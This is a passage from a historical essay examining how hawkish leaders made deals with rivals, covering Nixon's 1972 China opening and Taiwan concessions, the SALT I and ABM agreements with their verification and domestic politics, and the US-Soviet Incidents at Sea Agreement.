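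Kissinger's largest concessions concerned Taiwan. On his first day in Beijing in July 1971, he told Zhou that the United States did not support an independent Taiwan and would withdraw two-thirds of its forces from the island once the Vietnam War ended. He also said he expected to settle the question of diplomatic relations early in Nixon's second term. Zhou then said for the first time that the prospects for relations were "hopeful". Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that Taiwan had come up only briefly in that meeting, but Burr counts about nine pages on it in the meeting's 46-page record.

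Washington also gave China military intelligence. On 23 February 1972, during Nixon's visit, Kissinger briefed the deputy foreign minister, Qiao Guanhua, and Marshal Ye Jianying, one of the four marshals who had written the reports of 1969. According to *Nixon's Trip to China* (Burr, 2003), Kissinger gave them specific numbers for the Soviet divisions, aircraft and missiles along the Chinese border. He went into most detail on nuclear weapons, including the explosive power of the warheads on four types of short-range missile. He said that only Nixon and the aides in the room knew about the briefing in the American government, and that even the intelligence officers who had prepared the material did not know its purpose.

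Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, had offered this information in January without being asked for it and without asking for anything in return. Ye called it "very useful" and an "important indication" that the Americans wanted better relations. Sharing it was harder to fake than words alone, because revealing what American intelligence knew about Soviet forces was a risk that would have made little sense if Kissinger had been planning to side with Moscow.

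The briefing is hard to reconcile with *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, in which Kissinger had told Nixon seven months earlier that the United States had "no intention of colluding with China" against the Soviet Union. Nixon went further than the briefing and told Zhou that Washington would oppose Soviet aggression against China. Burr points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger knew how they would do so. When Kissinger's staff had once studied the question, they could suggest only a UN resolution.

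### A communiqué that recorded disagreement

Joint statements usually leave out whatever the two sides dispute. The Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (2013) recounts that the Chinese draft stressed the differences instead, and that Kissinger at first objected. The final text, issued at the end of the visit, kept the Chinese approach, and each side stated its own views. The extracts in Teaching American History's *Joint Statement Following Discussions with Leaders of the People's Republic of China* include China's firm support for the peoples of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, whose communist forces were then fighting the United States and its allies. The two governments also acknowledged "essential differences" in their social systems and foreign policies, but agreed on a few principles, such as non-aggression and respect for each other's territory.

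This format suited two hawks because neither had to endorse the other's views, and each could show critics at home a paragraph in which he had conceded nothing.

Taiwan was harder, because the two sides had to say something compatible about it. In the statements reproduced by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China rejected any formula that implied two Chinas or an independent Taiwan. The United States said that it "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the strait believe in one China that includes Taiwan, and that it "does not challenge that position". It restated its interest in a peaceful settlement, accepted the withdrawal of all its forces from Taiwan as an "ultimate objective", and said it would reduce them in the meantime as tension in the area eased.

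The wording worked because it accurately described what Chiang and Mao both claimed, which was to govern a single China that included Taiwan. The Americans reported this shared belief without adopting it and, as PBS observes, avoided the question of who should govern that China. The promise to withdraw had no date and depended on tension in the area easing, which also gave Beijing a reason to want the Vietnam War to end.

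Nixon and Zhou Enlai knowingly put off the question of Taiwan. Nixon told Zhou that the American left, the American right and India's supporters all wanted the trip to fail, and that the wrong public words could make it "impossible for me to deliver on what I can do". Zhou answered that China had already waited 22 years to settle the question and could wait longer. After the trip, Nixon ordered his senior officials not to elaborate on the communiqué's passages about Taiwan.

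Nixon was plainer in private than in the communiqué, telling Zhou that Taiwan was part of China and that he would not support any movement for its independence. In 1998, Bill Clinton became the first president to say publicly that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Burr. Tucker accepts that the opening served the national interest, but argues that Nixon and Kissinger gave up more than they needed to and hid it because they doubted that Americans would accept it. If Tucker is right, a hawk's reputation is a poor guarantee of a careful bargain, and people who trusted Nixon on China did so without having seen the terms.

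### The conservative revolt

Nixon's announcement in July 1971 that he would visit China angered many of his oldest supporters. Time's *The Right Wing v. Nixon* reported that twelve conservatives, led by William F. Buckley of the *National Review*, had resolved to "suspend our support" of the administration. William Loeb, who published the main newspaper in New Hampshire, called the proposed visit "immoral, indecent, insane". That September the Ripon Society (1971) reported that Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative student group, had also voted to suspend its support. These conservatives also objected to welfare reform, deficits and cuts in defence spending, but *Time* called China the final straw for many of them.

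On 25 October 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing and expelled Chiang's representatives. Kissinger was on his way home from a second visit to Beijing, and the trip probably made it harder for American diplomats to keep a place for Taiwan.

Buckley's group then chose John Ashbrook, a congressman from Ohio, to run against Nixon for the Republican nomination. The American Conservative's *When Conservatives Tried to Throw Out Richard Nixon* describes how the White House tried to prevent this. In December Vice President Spiro Agnew promised Buckley and a colleague a substantial increase in the defence budget. Other officials offered to keep Agnew, a favourite of conservatives, on the ticket. So a hawk who acted against type also had to offer concessions, including more military spending, much as dovish presidents do for treaties.

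Ashbrook ran anyway, with the slogan "No Left Turns". New Hampshire voted on 7 March 1972, eight days after Nixon came home from China. Nixon won just over 67 per cent, the liberal Republican Pete McCloskey 19.8 per cent and Ashbrook 9.7 per cent. Ashbrook's best result was 9.8 per cent in California in June. By August he had endorsed Nixon "with great reluctance". The Democratic candidate, George McGovern, was far to Nixon's left, so conservatives who disliked a hawk's concession had no better option in November.

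### Whether a Democrat could have gone

Polls suggest that Nixon faced less public hostility than the saying about him implies. Kafura, in *What Nixon's 1972 China Trip Says About US-China Relations Today*, cites a Harris poll from May 1971, two months before Nixon announced his visit, in which 70 per cent of Americans wanted friendlier relations with China. In July, 66 per cent thought the planned visit was a good thing. In 1967, 70 per cent had called China the greatest threat to their security, according to The Wire China's *The Birth, Life and Death of Engagement* (2020), but people may want better relations with a country because they fear it.

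The trip was popular. Gallup's *Nixon China Visit Game Changer* reports that 68 per cent of Americans expected it to be very or fairly effective at improving world peace. Seventy-four per cent described the Chinese as hardworking, up from 37 per cent in 1966. Nixon's approval rating rose from 53 to 56 per cent, which could be sampling error. He had not counted on much of a gain. According to the USC US-China Institute's *Getting to Know You*, he had complained to an aide in April 1971 that the China initiative "doesn't help us with folks".

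Tucker thinks someone else would almost certainly have gone to China if Nixon had not. The lobby that had defended Taiwan in Washington for twenty years was falling apart, and in 1970 Taiwan's embassy had trouble arranging a breakfast for Chiang's son and heir. Nixon feared that another politician, probably a member of Congress, would reach Beijing first, and he asked the Chinese not to let that happen. Mao did not insist on a Republican president, and told Nixon that if the Democrats returned to office, "we cannot avoid contacting them".

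These are good reasons to doubt that only Nixon could have gone, but they do not show that a Democrat would have found it as easy. The polls of 1971 were taken when no leading Republican was campaigning against the idea, and Nixon had built much of his early career on such campaigns. Under a President Humphrey, Buckley's twelve might have had most of the Republican Party behind them, and voters who agreed with them would have had a Republican candidate to support in November. A Democrat could probably have made the trip by the early 1970s, but he would have had to promise less on Taiwan or accept more political damage at home.

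Later events also fit the saying poorly. Burr notes that Gerald Ford, the Republican who succeeded Nixon in 1974, could not break with Taiwan without enraging his party's right wing. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, recognised Beijing in January 1979. Fewer people in his party cared about Taiwan, and in this case that seems to have mattered more than a reputation for toughness.

### A common enemy and no weapons

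Neither country gave up any weapons in 1972. In another Harris poll that Kafura cites, 76 per cent of Americans wanted an agreement with China to control nuclear weapons, but just before the visit only 22 per cent expected one. The communiqué set no limit on China's nuclear force, which China went on building. The only military promise was the American one to withdraw from Taiwan, and Beijing could check that by watching the troops leave. Nixon didn't have to ask China for inspections, and the Senate didn't have to vote on whether China would comply.

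The two governments also had unusually little to fear from each other then. Mao told Nixon that aggression between their countries was "not a major issue", since the Americans were withdrawing troops from Asia and China kept its own at home. Neither side had the incentive to cheat that players have in the prisoner's dilemma, because both benefited mainly from Moscow's anxiety, and neither could take that benefit from the other.

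The marshals' reports and Kissinger's briefing show that people on both sides were thinking about Moscow from the start. Some writers still doubt that the Soviet threat mattered so much. The Diplomat (2021) argues that nobody in 1972 saw the summit as creating an anti-Soviet front, and that its real importance lay in the television pictures, which changed how Americans thought about China. That may be a fair account of what the public saw, since the reports and the briefing were secret at the time.

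The two countries' shared opposition to the Soviet Union also helps explain how long their friendship lasted. Kissinger kept briefing the Chinese on Soviet forces until October 1975, when relations had soured and they turned a briefing down. Relations recovered, but the journalist Robert Keatley argues in *War, Politics and 10 Million Girls* that the Soviet collapse in 1991 removed the bond that had let the two governments overlook their other differences. Washington had meanwhile signed agreements with the Soviet Union that did limit weapons, the first of them in Moscow in May 1972, three months after Nixon left China.

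## SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972: accepting limits in order to compete

On 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of talks, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The permanent one, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences that use radars to track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972). Each country promised not to defend its whole territory. It could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

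The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The figures below come from Cameron, Henry Maar's chapter in Johns and Lerner's *The Cold War at Home and Abroad* (2018), and *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the summit.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
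| Total under the freeze | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Long-range bombers (not limited) | about 450 | about 190 |

Each side could add submarine launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only by scrapping the same number of older launchers. The agreement left out bombers because the two sides could not agree whether American aircraft based in Europe should count. Nixon had promised voters in 1968 that he would restore American nuclear superiority, but the agreement he signed allowed the Soviet Union 648 more launchers than the United States.

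### What the launcher count left out

By 1972 a single American missile could carry several warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), and send each to a different target. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union had none. An American submarine counted as 16 launchers under the freeze, but its new Poseidon missiles could carry ten warheads each, for a total of 160. Kissinger's office expected MIRVs to raise the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos. Maar reports that American warheads were on course to outnumber Soviet ones by four to one when the freeze ended in 1977.

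This lead was bound to shrink, because the largest Soviet missiles were much bigger than the American ones and could eventually carry more warheads each. Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department at the talks, foresaw this in 1969, according to his biography, *America's Cold Warrior*. In August 1973 the US defense secretary announced that the Soviet Union had successfully tested its own MIRVs.

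A ban would have prevented this, but each side offered terms that suited itself. The Americans wanted to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspection. They had already tested their own MIRVs, so a ban on testing would have kept the Soviet Union behind. Moscow wanted to ban production and deployment, without inspectors, which would have left it free to catch up in testing. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department diplomat whom Maar cites, thought the White House had designed its proposal to fail. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, later wrote that neither side had really been trying for a ban.

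### A programme that Congress would not pay for

The American missile defence programme was in trouble well before the treaty limited it. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson's administration announced Sentinel, a system with sites near several large cities. Residents of Seattle, Chicago and Boston did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and many scientists argued that the system would not work. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, a plan for twelve sites that would start by protecting missile fields, far from most voters. Even so, the Senate split 50–50 that August on funding the first phase, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie.

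Nixon and Kissinger wanted Safeguard partly as a bargaining chip, something they could trade away in negotiations. Moscow wanted to limit missile defences but keep building missiles, and in December 1970 it formally proposed a treaty on defences alone. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, use Nixon's secret White House recordings to show how he held out for limits on both defences and missiles. In January 1971 Kissinger offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a treaty on defences in return for a freeze on new land-based missiles. He made the offer through a private channel that he and Nixon hid from the secretaries of state and defence and from Smith. The Soviet leaders accepted the outline that spring.

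While he waited for their answer, Nixon asked leading senators not to weaken his position by opposing Safeguard, and he insisted that his staff quash stories that the administration doubted the system. The administration had plenty of doubts in private, and Kissinger's office wrote before the summit that "We could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances," adding that even a four-site version had found support mainly as a bargaining chip. Nixon made the same point in the U.S. State Department's published *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*: "We couldn't get any more ABM sites if it were flying."

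The value of a bargaining chip like this depends on how likely the rival thinks it is to be built. Suppose, for illustration, that a full Safeguard system would do Moscow 10 units of harm and the freeze would do it 3. Moscow should then accept the freeze only if it thinks the chance that Congress will fund Safeguard is above 30 per cent. Soviet leaders followed American politics closely, and the Senate vote gave them good reason to think that chance was fairly low. If they accepted anyway, either they greatly feared American technology or the freeze did them little harm.

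Kissinger's office conceded that perhaps the Soviet Union had never intended to build more land-based missiles, but claimed that the limit on submarines had a greater effect. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, but the agreement limited it to 62. The United States gave up almost nothing in return, because it had no plans for more land-based missiles and its next submarine could not be ready before 1978.

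### Advantage, stability or politics at home

Schelling and other arms control theorists supported the agreements because they expected them to make the nuclear balance more stable. A country that strikes first can destroy some of its enemy's missiles, and if it has good defences it may hope to shoot down the rest when the enemy retaliates. Defences can therefore make a first strike more tempting, and they give the other side a reason to build more missiles to get through them. If both sides stay vulnerable, neither gains by striking first. Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers, reasoned this way and wanted few interceptors or none.

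The Pentagon's leaders had a different aim, as Maurer shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. But by autumn 1969 they had concluded that Congress would pay for only two missile-defence sites in the near future, so they wanted a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two sites each, and Moscow immediately agreed in principle.

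That summer the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they protected only missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, and the delegations argued over new ratios for most of a year. Laird and Packard then asked for the right to place thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union kept only its existing site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger had concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality, and Nixon rejected the request.

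Laird and Packard got some of what they wanted. The treaty let the United States run a missile defence site, test components and research new kinds of defence. It also let either side leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its "supreme interests", a clause that Smith's camp and the Soviet negotiators had thought unnecessary. Smith's camp saw the treaty's limits as permanent, but Maurer argues that the Pentagon saw them as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until Congress was ready to pay for a full system.

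Cameron puts more weight on domestic politics. He doubts that stability explains SALT I, because the agreements left both sides free to make their missiles more accurate and add warheads, which made a first strike more feasible in theory. In his account, Nixon shared many of his critics' doubts but accepted the agreements because the backlash against the Vietnam War had made new weapons hard to fund. Cameron accepts Maurer's point that the deal moved the arms race into technology, where the United States was strong.

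The recordings mostly support Cameron on Nixon himself. In one conversation that Maar quotes, Nixon told Kissinger to "just make any kind of damn deal", and in another he said SALT was basically for "placating the critics". A president carefully seeking a military advantage would hardly have talked like this. But he also told his chief of staff SALT was "enormously important", apparently because of its effect on Washington. Maurer's account fits the officials who fought over the terms better than it fits the president, who needed a deal before the 1972 election. A desire for stability explains Smith's support but not much about why the hawks agreed, although Nixon borrowed the theorists' language when he presented the agreements to Congress.

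### Whether strength brings agreement

Many hawks conclude from cases like this that a rival accepts limits only once it sees that it cannot win the race. *Arms races and arms control* (Kydd, 2000) presents a formal model of this view. In the model, two states have a dispute, and at least one is unsure whether the other can bear higher military spending. This uncertainty leads to arms races, which can then reduce it by showing which side can keep up. Kydd finds that arms races may therefore make war less likely. Arms control is hard to achieve while the uncertainty lasts. On this reasoning, SALT I became possible once a few years of competition had shown that the Soviet Union would outbuild the United States in launchers and that the United States was well ahead in warheads.

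In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025), a former Pentagon arms control official, recommends a "dual-track" strategy of building weapons to close a gap while offering to limit them. In 1967 Johnson proposed a freeze on missiles and an end to missile defences, but Moscow refused. Washington then went ahead with MIRVs and its own defences, and less than five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. Cooper finds the same pattern in the 1980s, when NATO deployed new missiles in Europe before the INF Treaty.

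Amy Woolf, a former congressional analyst, objects that correlation is not causation. She argues that Soviet leaders had other reasons to negotiate, including their budget and domestic politics, and that the American build-up may sometimes have been unnecessary. Cooper accepts that these factors matter and calls his own evidence circumstantial. But he answers that Gorbachev's reforms, which Woolf stresses for the later treaties, cannot explain a breakthrough in 1972.

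However, Cooper's own account suggests another explanation. He points out that governments tend to favour a freeze when they are ahead and reject one when they are behind. The Soviet Union was well behind in missiles in 1967 but led in launchers by 1972, so a freeze had become more attractive to Moscow regardless of Safeguard. The ABM Treaty is therefore weaker support for the leverage argument than the sequence of events suggests.

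Another objection is that once a government starts building a weapon as a bargaining chip, the officials and officers responsible for it have reasons to keep it, and the president may be unable to trade it away. MIRVs are the best example. Cooper counts them as part of the pressure on Moscow, but Washington never gave them up. In June 1969 two of Kissinger's scientific advisers warned that a few more weeks of testing might make the weapon accurate enough to look like preparation for a first strike, and forty senators backed a moratorium on tests, but the tests continued. Nitze favoured a ban in 1969 but changed his mind within months, partly, he later wrote, because the United States had come to rely more on MIRVs.

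A good bargaining chip has to worry the rival while its owner remains willing to give it up, and few weapons meet both conditions for long. Congress had never much wanted Safeguard, which made it easier to trade but also less of a threat. Nitze warned that if the first agreement limited defences and left cuts in heavy Soviet missiles for later, Congress would stop paying for Safeguard and American negotiators would have nothing left to offer.

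### Checking by satellite

With no inspectors, each side relied on its satellites to check the other's compliance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the two sides therefore promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. The ABM Treaty also barred them from deliberately concealing anything to impede that monitoring, though neither had to change its existing construction practices.

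Without this promise, either country could have jammed the other's satellites or covered its own silos and called this the ordinary protection of military secrets. Under the treaty, deliberately hiding something was itself a violation, so the other side could complain to the Standing Consultative Commission without first proving what lay under the cover.

The freeze counted launchers, even though warheads mattered more, partly because satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Inspectors might not have solved this problem. A Soviet negotiator told Nitze that a country could easily swap multiple warheads for single ones just before an inspection, and Nitze came to believe that this took only six hours.

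Some of the rules concerned what a site could be used for. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar deep inside it might also guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar broke this rule.

Smith's camp pointed out that a complete ban on missile defences would have been easier to verify, since any test would have been a violation. Maurer writes that Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. They preferred weaker checks when strict ones would have restricted their own side, even though hawks have a reputation for demanding strict verification.

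### The price at home

Nixon expected most of the opposition to come from the right. Before the agreements were final, he told Haig to form a small team to win over hawkish senators and commentators one at a time. Nixon thought the best argument was that he would push ahead as fast as possible with every weapon the agreements did not cover. These included MIRVs, the B-1 bomber and a new submarine missile, later called Trident. The first version of Trident would let submarines patrol about 35 million square miles of ocean instead of four million. Cameron also lists early studies for the MX, a large land-based missile, and notes that Laird considered such improvements essential. Whatever Kissinger said later about the bomber and submarine, Nixon clearly thought he needed them to sell the deal.

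On 3 August 1972 the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Henry Jackson voted for it, although he had helped save Safeguard in 1969 and complained that the treaty restrained a programme in which the United States led.

Jackson responded to the freeze by proposing an amendment requiring that no future agreement hold the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" those allowed to the Soviet Union. The amendment amounted to a rebuke of the agreement Nixon had just signed, but the administration supported it. Maar explains that Nixon owed Jackson for his help with Safeguard and Vietnam, and that Kissinger later admitted he had been too preoccupied with Vietnam to notice what the amendment implied. Congress approved the freeze in September with the amendment attached. A year later, under pressure from Jackson, the administration purged the Arms Control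 and Disarmament Agency, which Smith had led. Smith and 14 other senior officials left, and the agency lost 50 of its 230 employees and a third of its budget.

In 1974 the two governments cut the number of missile defence sites each could have from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States shut down its only site, at Grand Forks in North Dakota, in 1976. The withdrawal clause that the Pentagon had insisted on proved more useful to American hawks than the site did. George W. Bush invoked the clause in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty six months later.

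## The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I. The agreement set rules for American and Soviet warships and military aircraft that met on or over the high seas, and it has outlasted both SALT I agreements.

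### A game of chicken

American and Soviet forces came so close together mainly because they were watching each other. In the 1940s and 1950s most of the dangerous encounters were in the air, and *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites one estimate that more than 200 American airmen were lost in them. During the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one and began following American carriers around the world. Its ships aimed weapons at carrier groups, fired flares, shone searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously near carriers that were launching aircraft. American jets flew low over Soviet ships, and American destroyers "shouldered" Soviet ones, steering into contact to make them turn away. David Winkler's history of these confrontations lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, according to Bogart's review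 of the book, *Incidents at Sea*.

Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who became head of the US Navy in 1970, called all this "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". He had taken part in it himself in 1962 as captain of a destroyer in the Baltic.

The best-known collisions involved the American destroyer *Walker*, which was helping to screen the carrier *Hornet* during an exercise in the Sea of Japan in May 1967. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) draws on accounts from both sides. The Soviet destroyer *Veskii* had orders to watch the carrier group. To photograph a new type of American escort ship for the Soviet intelligence officers aboard, it had to get within 200 to 300 metres of the ship. The American destroyers tried to keep *Veskii* away, and shortly after noon on 10 May *Walker* and *Veskii* scraped along each other's sides. *Walker*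 was moving at about 28 knots, by the Soviet captain's account. The next day *Walker* collided with a second Soviet destroyer, *Gordyi*, and left two holes in it.

Nobody was hurt, but both governments protested and the first collision made the front page of the *New York Times*. Gorshkov told a Soviet newspaper that the American captain must have intended the collision, because his crew had lowered fenders over the side beforehand. Gerald Ford, then leader of the Republicans in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases.

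Crews had even less time to think when aircraft were involved. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the American carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that it crashed into the water while attempting another, killing everyone aboard. A carrier's crew cannot easily tell whether a bomber is showing off or attacking, and Moscow could easily have suspected that the Americans had shot the plane down.

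### Four years from proposal to signature

The Johnson administration had proposed talks on safety at sea on 16 April 1968, as Winkler recounts in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Moscow ignored the proposal, even after the bomber crash. On 10 November 1970, a Soviet Foreign Ministry official told the American embassy that "competent organs" were ready to talk.

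Winkler considers several explanations for the change. A Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* the previous evening, with loss of life on the Soviet ship, but he doubts any bureaucracy reacts so quickly. Moscow may also have wanted to make up for its treatment of an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia. A Soviet captain gave an American delegate a more practical reason at a reception in Leningrad the following year. He said that the navy had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships, and that its leaders feared some of them lacked the maturity or skill to handle the ships safely.

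Officials in Washington worried mainly about what the Navy might lose. Before the talks, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of the military and intelligence issues. Warner, then under secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to Moscow that October. In a memorandum filed with Sonnenfeldt's *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971), Kissinger told Nixon that the delegations had reached a provisional understanding that met all the major American objectives. This was partly because the Soviets had agreed to postpone the question of how military aircraft should behave towards each other, which Warner had no authority to discuss.

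Warner expected the Soviets to want some concession on aircraft before giving final approval. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of Kissinger's aides, recommended another study to make sure the American position in a second round "would adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests". In *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) ordered the study and asked whether the navies or the governments should be the parties to any agreement. The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, days before Nixon left for Moscow. The two governments became the parties to the agreement, and naval officers were to run it.

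The negotiations took only two nine-day sessions. William D. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the naval staffs who conducted the talks and kept them out of politics. The SALT talks took far longer, but they dealt with much harder questions.

### The rules

The agreement required captains to follow the international rules of the road, the ordinary traffic rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Its other rules dealt with particular habits the two navies had developed.

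| Practice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Breaking into the other side's formations | Avoid manoeuvres that hinder the formation |
| Shadowing ships at very close range | Keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision |
| Crowding ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling | Stay well clear |
| Aiming weapons or making mock attack runs | No simulated attacks on ships or aircraft |
| Shining searchlights and firing flares | No lighting up a ship's bridge or launching objects towards it |
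| Buzzing ships from the air | Approach with great caution, perform no aerobatics overhead and drop nothing hazardous nearby |

Ships in sight of each other must use agreed signals to show their intentions. According to FAS, each side must normally give three to five days' notice of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through the naval attachés, the officers each navy posts to its embassy in the other capital. Delegations from the two navies meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

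A protocol signed in May 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships and other non-military vessels. The protocol was probably worth more to Moscow than to Washington, because the Soviet merchant fleet had grown from two million tons of capacity at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million, and the Soviet navy could not protect it everywhere. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that in the spring of 1972 Washington had considered harassing Soviet merchant ships on their way to Cuba.

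### Why there is no minimum distance

The Soviet negotiators wanted to set a minimum distance that ships and aircraft would have to keep from each other. This was the main disagreement by the end of the first round.

According to Winkler's paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Americans objected to a fixed distance for two reasons. First, it would have hindered their intelligence gathering more than the Soviets'. American warships made hundreds of visits to foreign ports and let the public aboard, so Soviet agents could study them up close in harbour. Soviet ships were much harder to visit, and the US Navy often had to approach them at sea. Second, a fixed distance would have surrounded every warship with a patch of ocean that others could not enter, and Washington did not want to set that precedent while governments were negotiating over the law of the sea.

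Moscow dropped its proposal in exchange for a promise that the two sides could discuss it again. Soviet officers raised it at later reviews and the Americans always refused, although some of the Americans told Winkler that it had probably been a sincere attempt to make encounters safer.

The United States accepted a vaguer rule so that it could keep spying, much as Laird and Packard accepted weaker checks on missile defences so that the country could keep testing. "Well clear" leaves a captain to decide how close is too close. Richard Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, argued in a 2018 piece for the U.S. Naval Institute that it may be time to agree on fixed distances between aircraft and between aircraft and ships. Radar and satellite navigation have made distances easy to measure, and modern sensors can work from farther away. American commanders also have a duty to defend their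 ships against hostile intent, which is hard to judge when a jet is passing at deck height.

### What two hawkish navies gained

Neither navy sought the agreement to save money or build goodwill. In March 1971 Zumwalt told a Senate committee that if the US Navy had to fight the Soviet navy in a conventional war, "we would lose". Gorshkov had built up the fleet that worried Zumwalt.

But the agreement required the two navies to give up very little. Neither had to scrap a ship or stay out of any part of the high seas, and both could go on following each other. They gave up harassment, which endangered their own crews and expensive ships. According to Inside Defense, American officials later declined a Russian proposal for a similar agreement on submarines. That agreement might have required the US Navy to give up more, because submarines depend on staying hidden.

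By 1970 both navies also had surveillance operations to protect. Soviet intelligence ships and aircraft regularly operated off both American coasts, where the Americans could harass them just as Soviet forces harassed American ships elsewhere. Redden and Saunders argue that this gave both sides a reason to want rules that would let them keep watching each other safely, but they think fear of escalation mattered more. The earlier incidents in the air had usually involved a few planes under constant orders from the ground. At sea, many ships might be close together, and a fight between two of them could draw in the rest before either government had decided how to respond.

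The Soviet navy's low standing among the Soviet armed services gave it a further reason to want the agreement. The agreement made it the only service with its own direct relationship with an American counterpart. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes Edward Melanson, an American captain who attended several reviews, as saying that the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviet navy saw it as a political agreement that set it apart from the other services.

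Zhang, a Chinese historian of naval diplomacy, is more sceptical. He argues from American records that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their strategies than about solving a shared problem, and that the agreement merely changed the form of their confrontation. He is probably right about the motives, but this is also why two hawkish navies could accept the agreement, since it let them make their rivalry safer without having to end it.

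### Violations that the victim can see

The agreement needed no inspectors because a pilot who buzzes a ship cannot hide it from the people on board. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player benefits from cheating on a deal only if the cheating is likely enough to go undetected. Violations of this agreement were almost certain to be noticed, and the victim could respond in kind the same day. Cheating also brought little lasting benefit. A captain who forces another ship to turn away has gained almost nothing by the following week, whereas a country that secretly builds missiles still has them after its rival finds out.

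However, both sides saw what happened to *Walker* and still blamed each other. The US Navy even misidentified the first Soviet destroyer as *Besslednyi*, and Streifer and Sabitov found the mistake still in its historical records more than fifty years later. In 1967 such disputes went straight to diplomats and newspapers, which made it hard for either side to admit fault. After 1972, naval officers discussed them in private and had common rules to judge them by.

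Vice Admiral John Weinel led the American delegation at the first review in May 1973. He told his officers not to posture, boast or look for secrets, and to accept that "the Russians could be right". An airline had failed to deliver the Soviet delegation's bags, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where his was, Weinel told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was. The review produced the protocol on merchant ships.

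Both sides changed their behavior in response to complaints. John Lehman, Reagan's hawkish Navy Secretary, wanted a fleet of almost 600 ships, but in 1983 he said that the agreement had "worked very well". He said that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a yearly review, the practice stopped. The US Navy had also changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

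### How well it worked

Pedrozo, a retired Navy lawyer, cites a retired American admiral's figure that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents had become far less common than they were before the agreement. That year the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones published a study of the agreement titled *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*.

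These figures do not show how much of the fall was due to the agreement. Redden and Saunders point out that incidents had already dropped markedly in late 1968 and 1969, when there were no rules, and rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held a worldwide exercise with more than 200 ships. A comparison that starts from a bad year will make the agreement look more effective than it was. Relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, which might have reduced incidents anyway. But crews who had new rules and somewhere to send complaints may have reported incidents they would once have ignored, so the real fall could have been larger. The count also depends on what each navy regarded as an incident.

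The agreement's record in crises is stronger evidence, because improved relations cannot explain it. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo says no serious incidents occurred between them, and partly credits the agreement.

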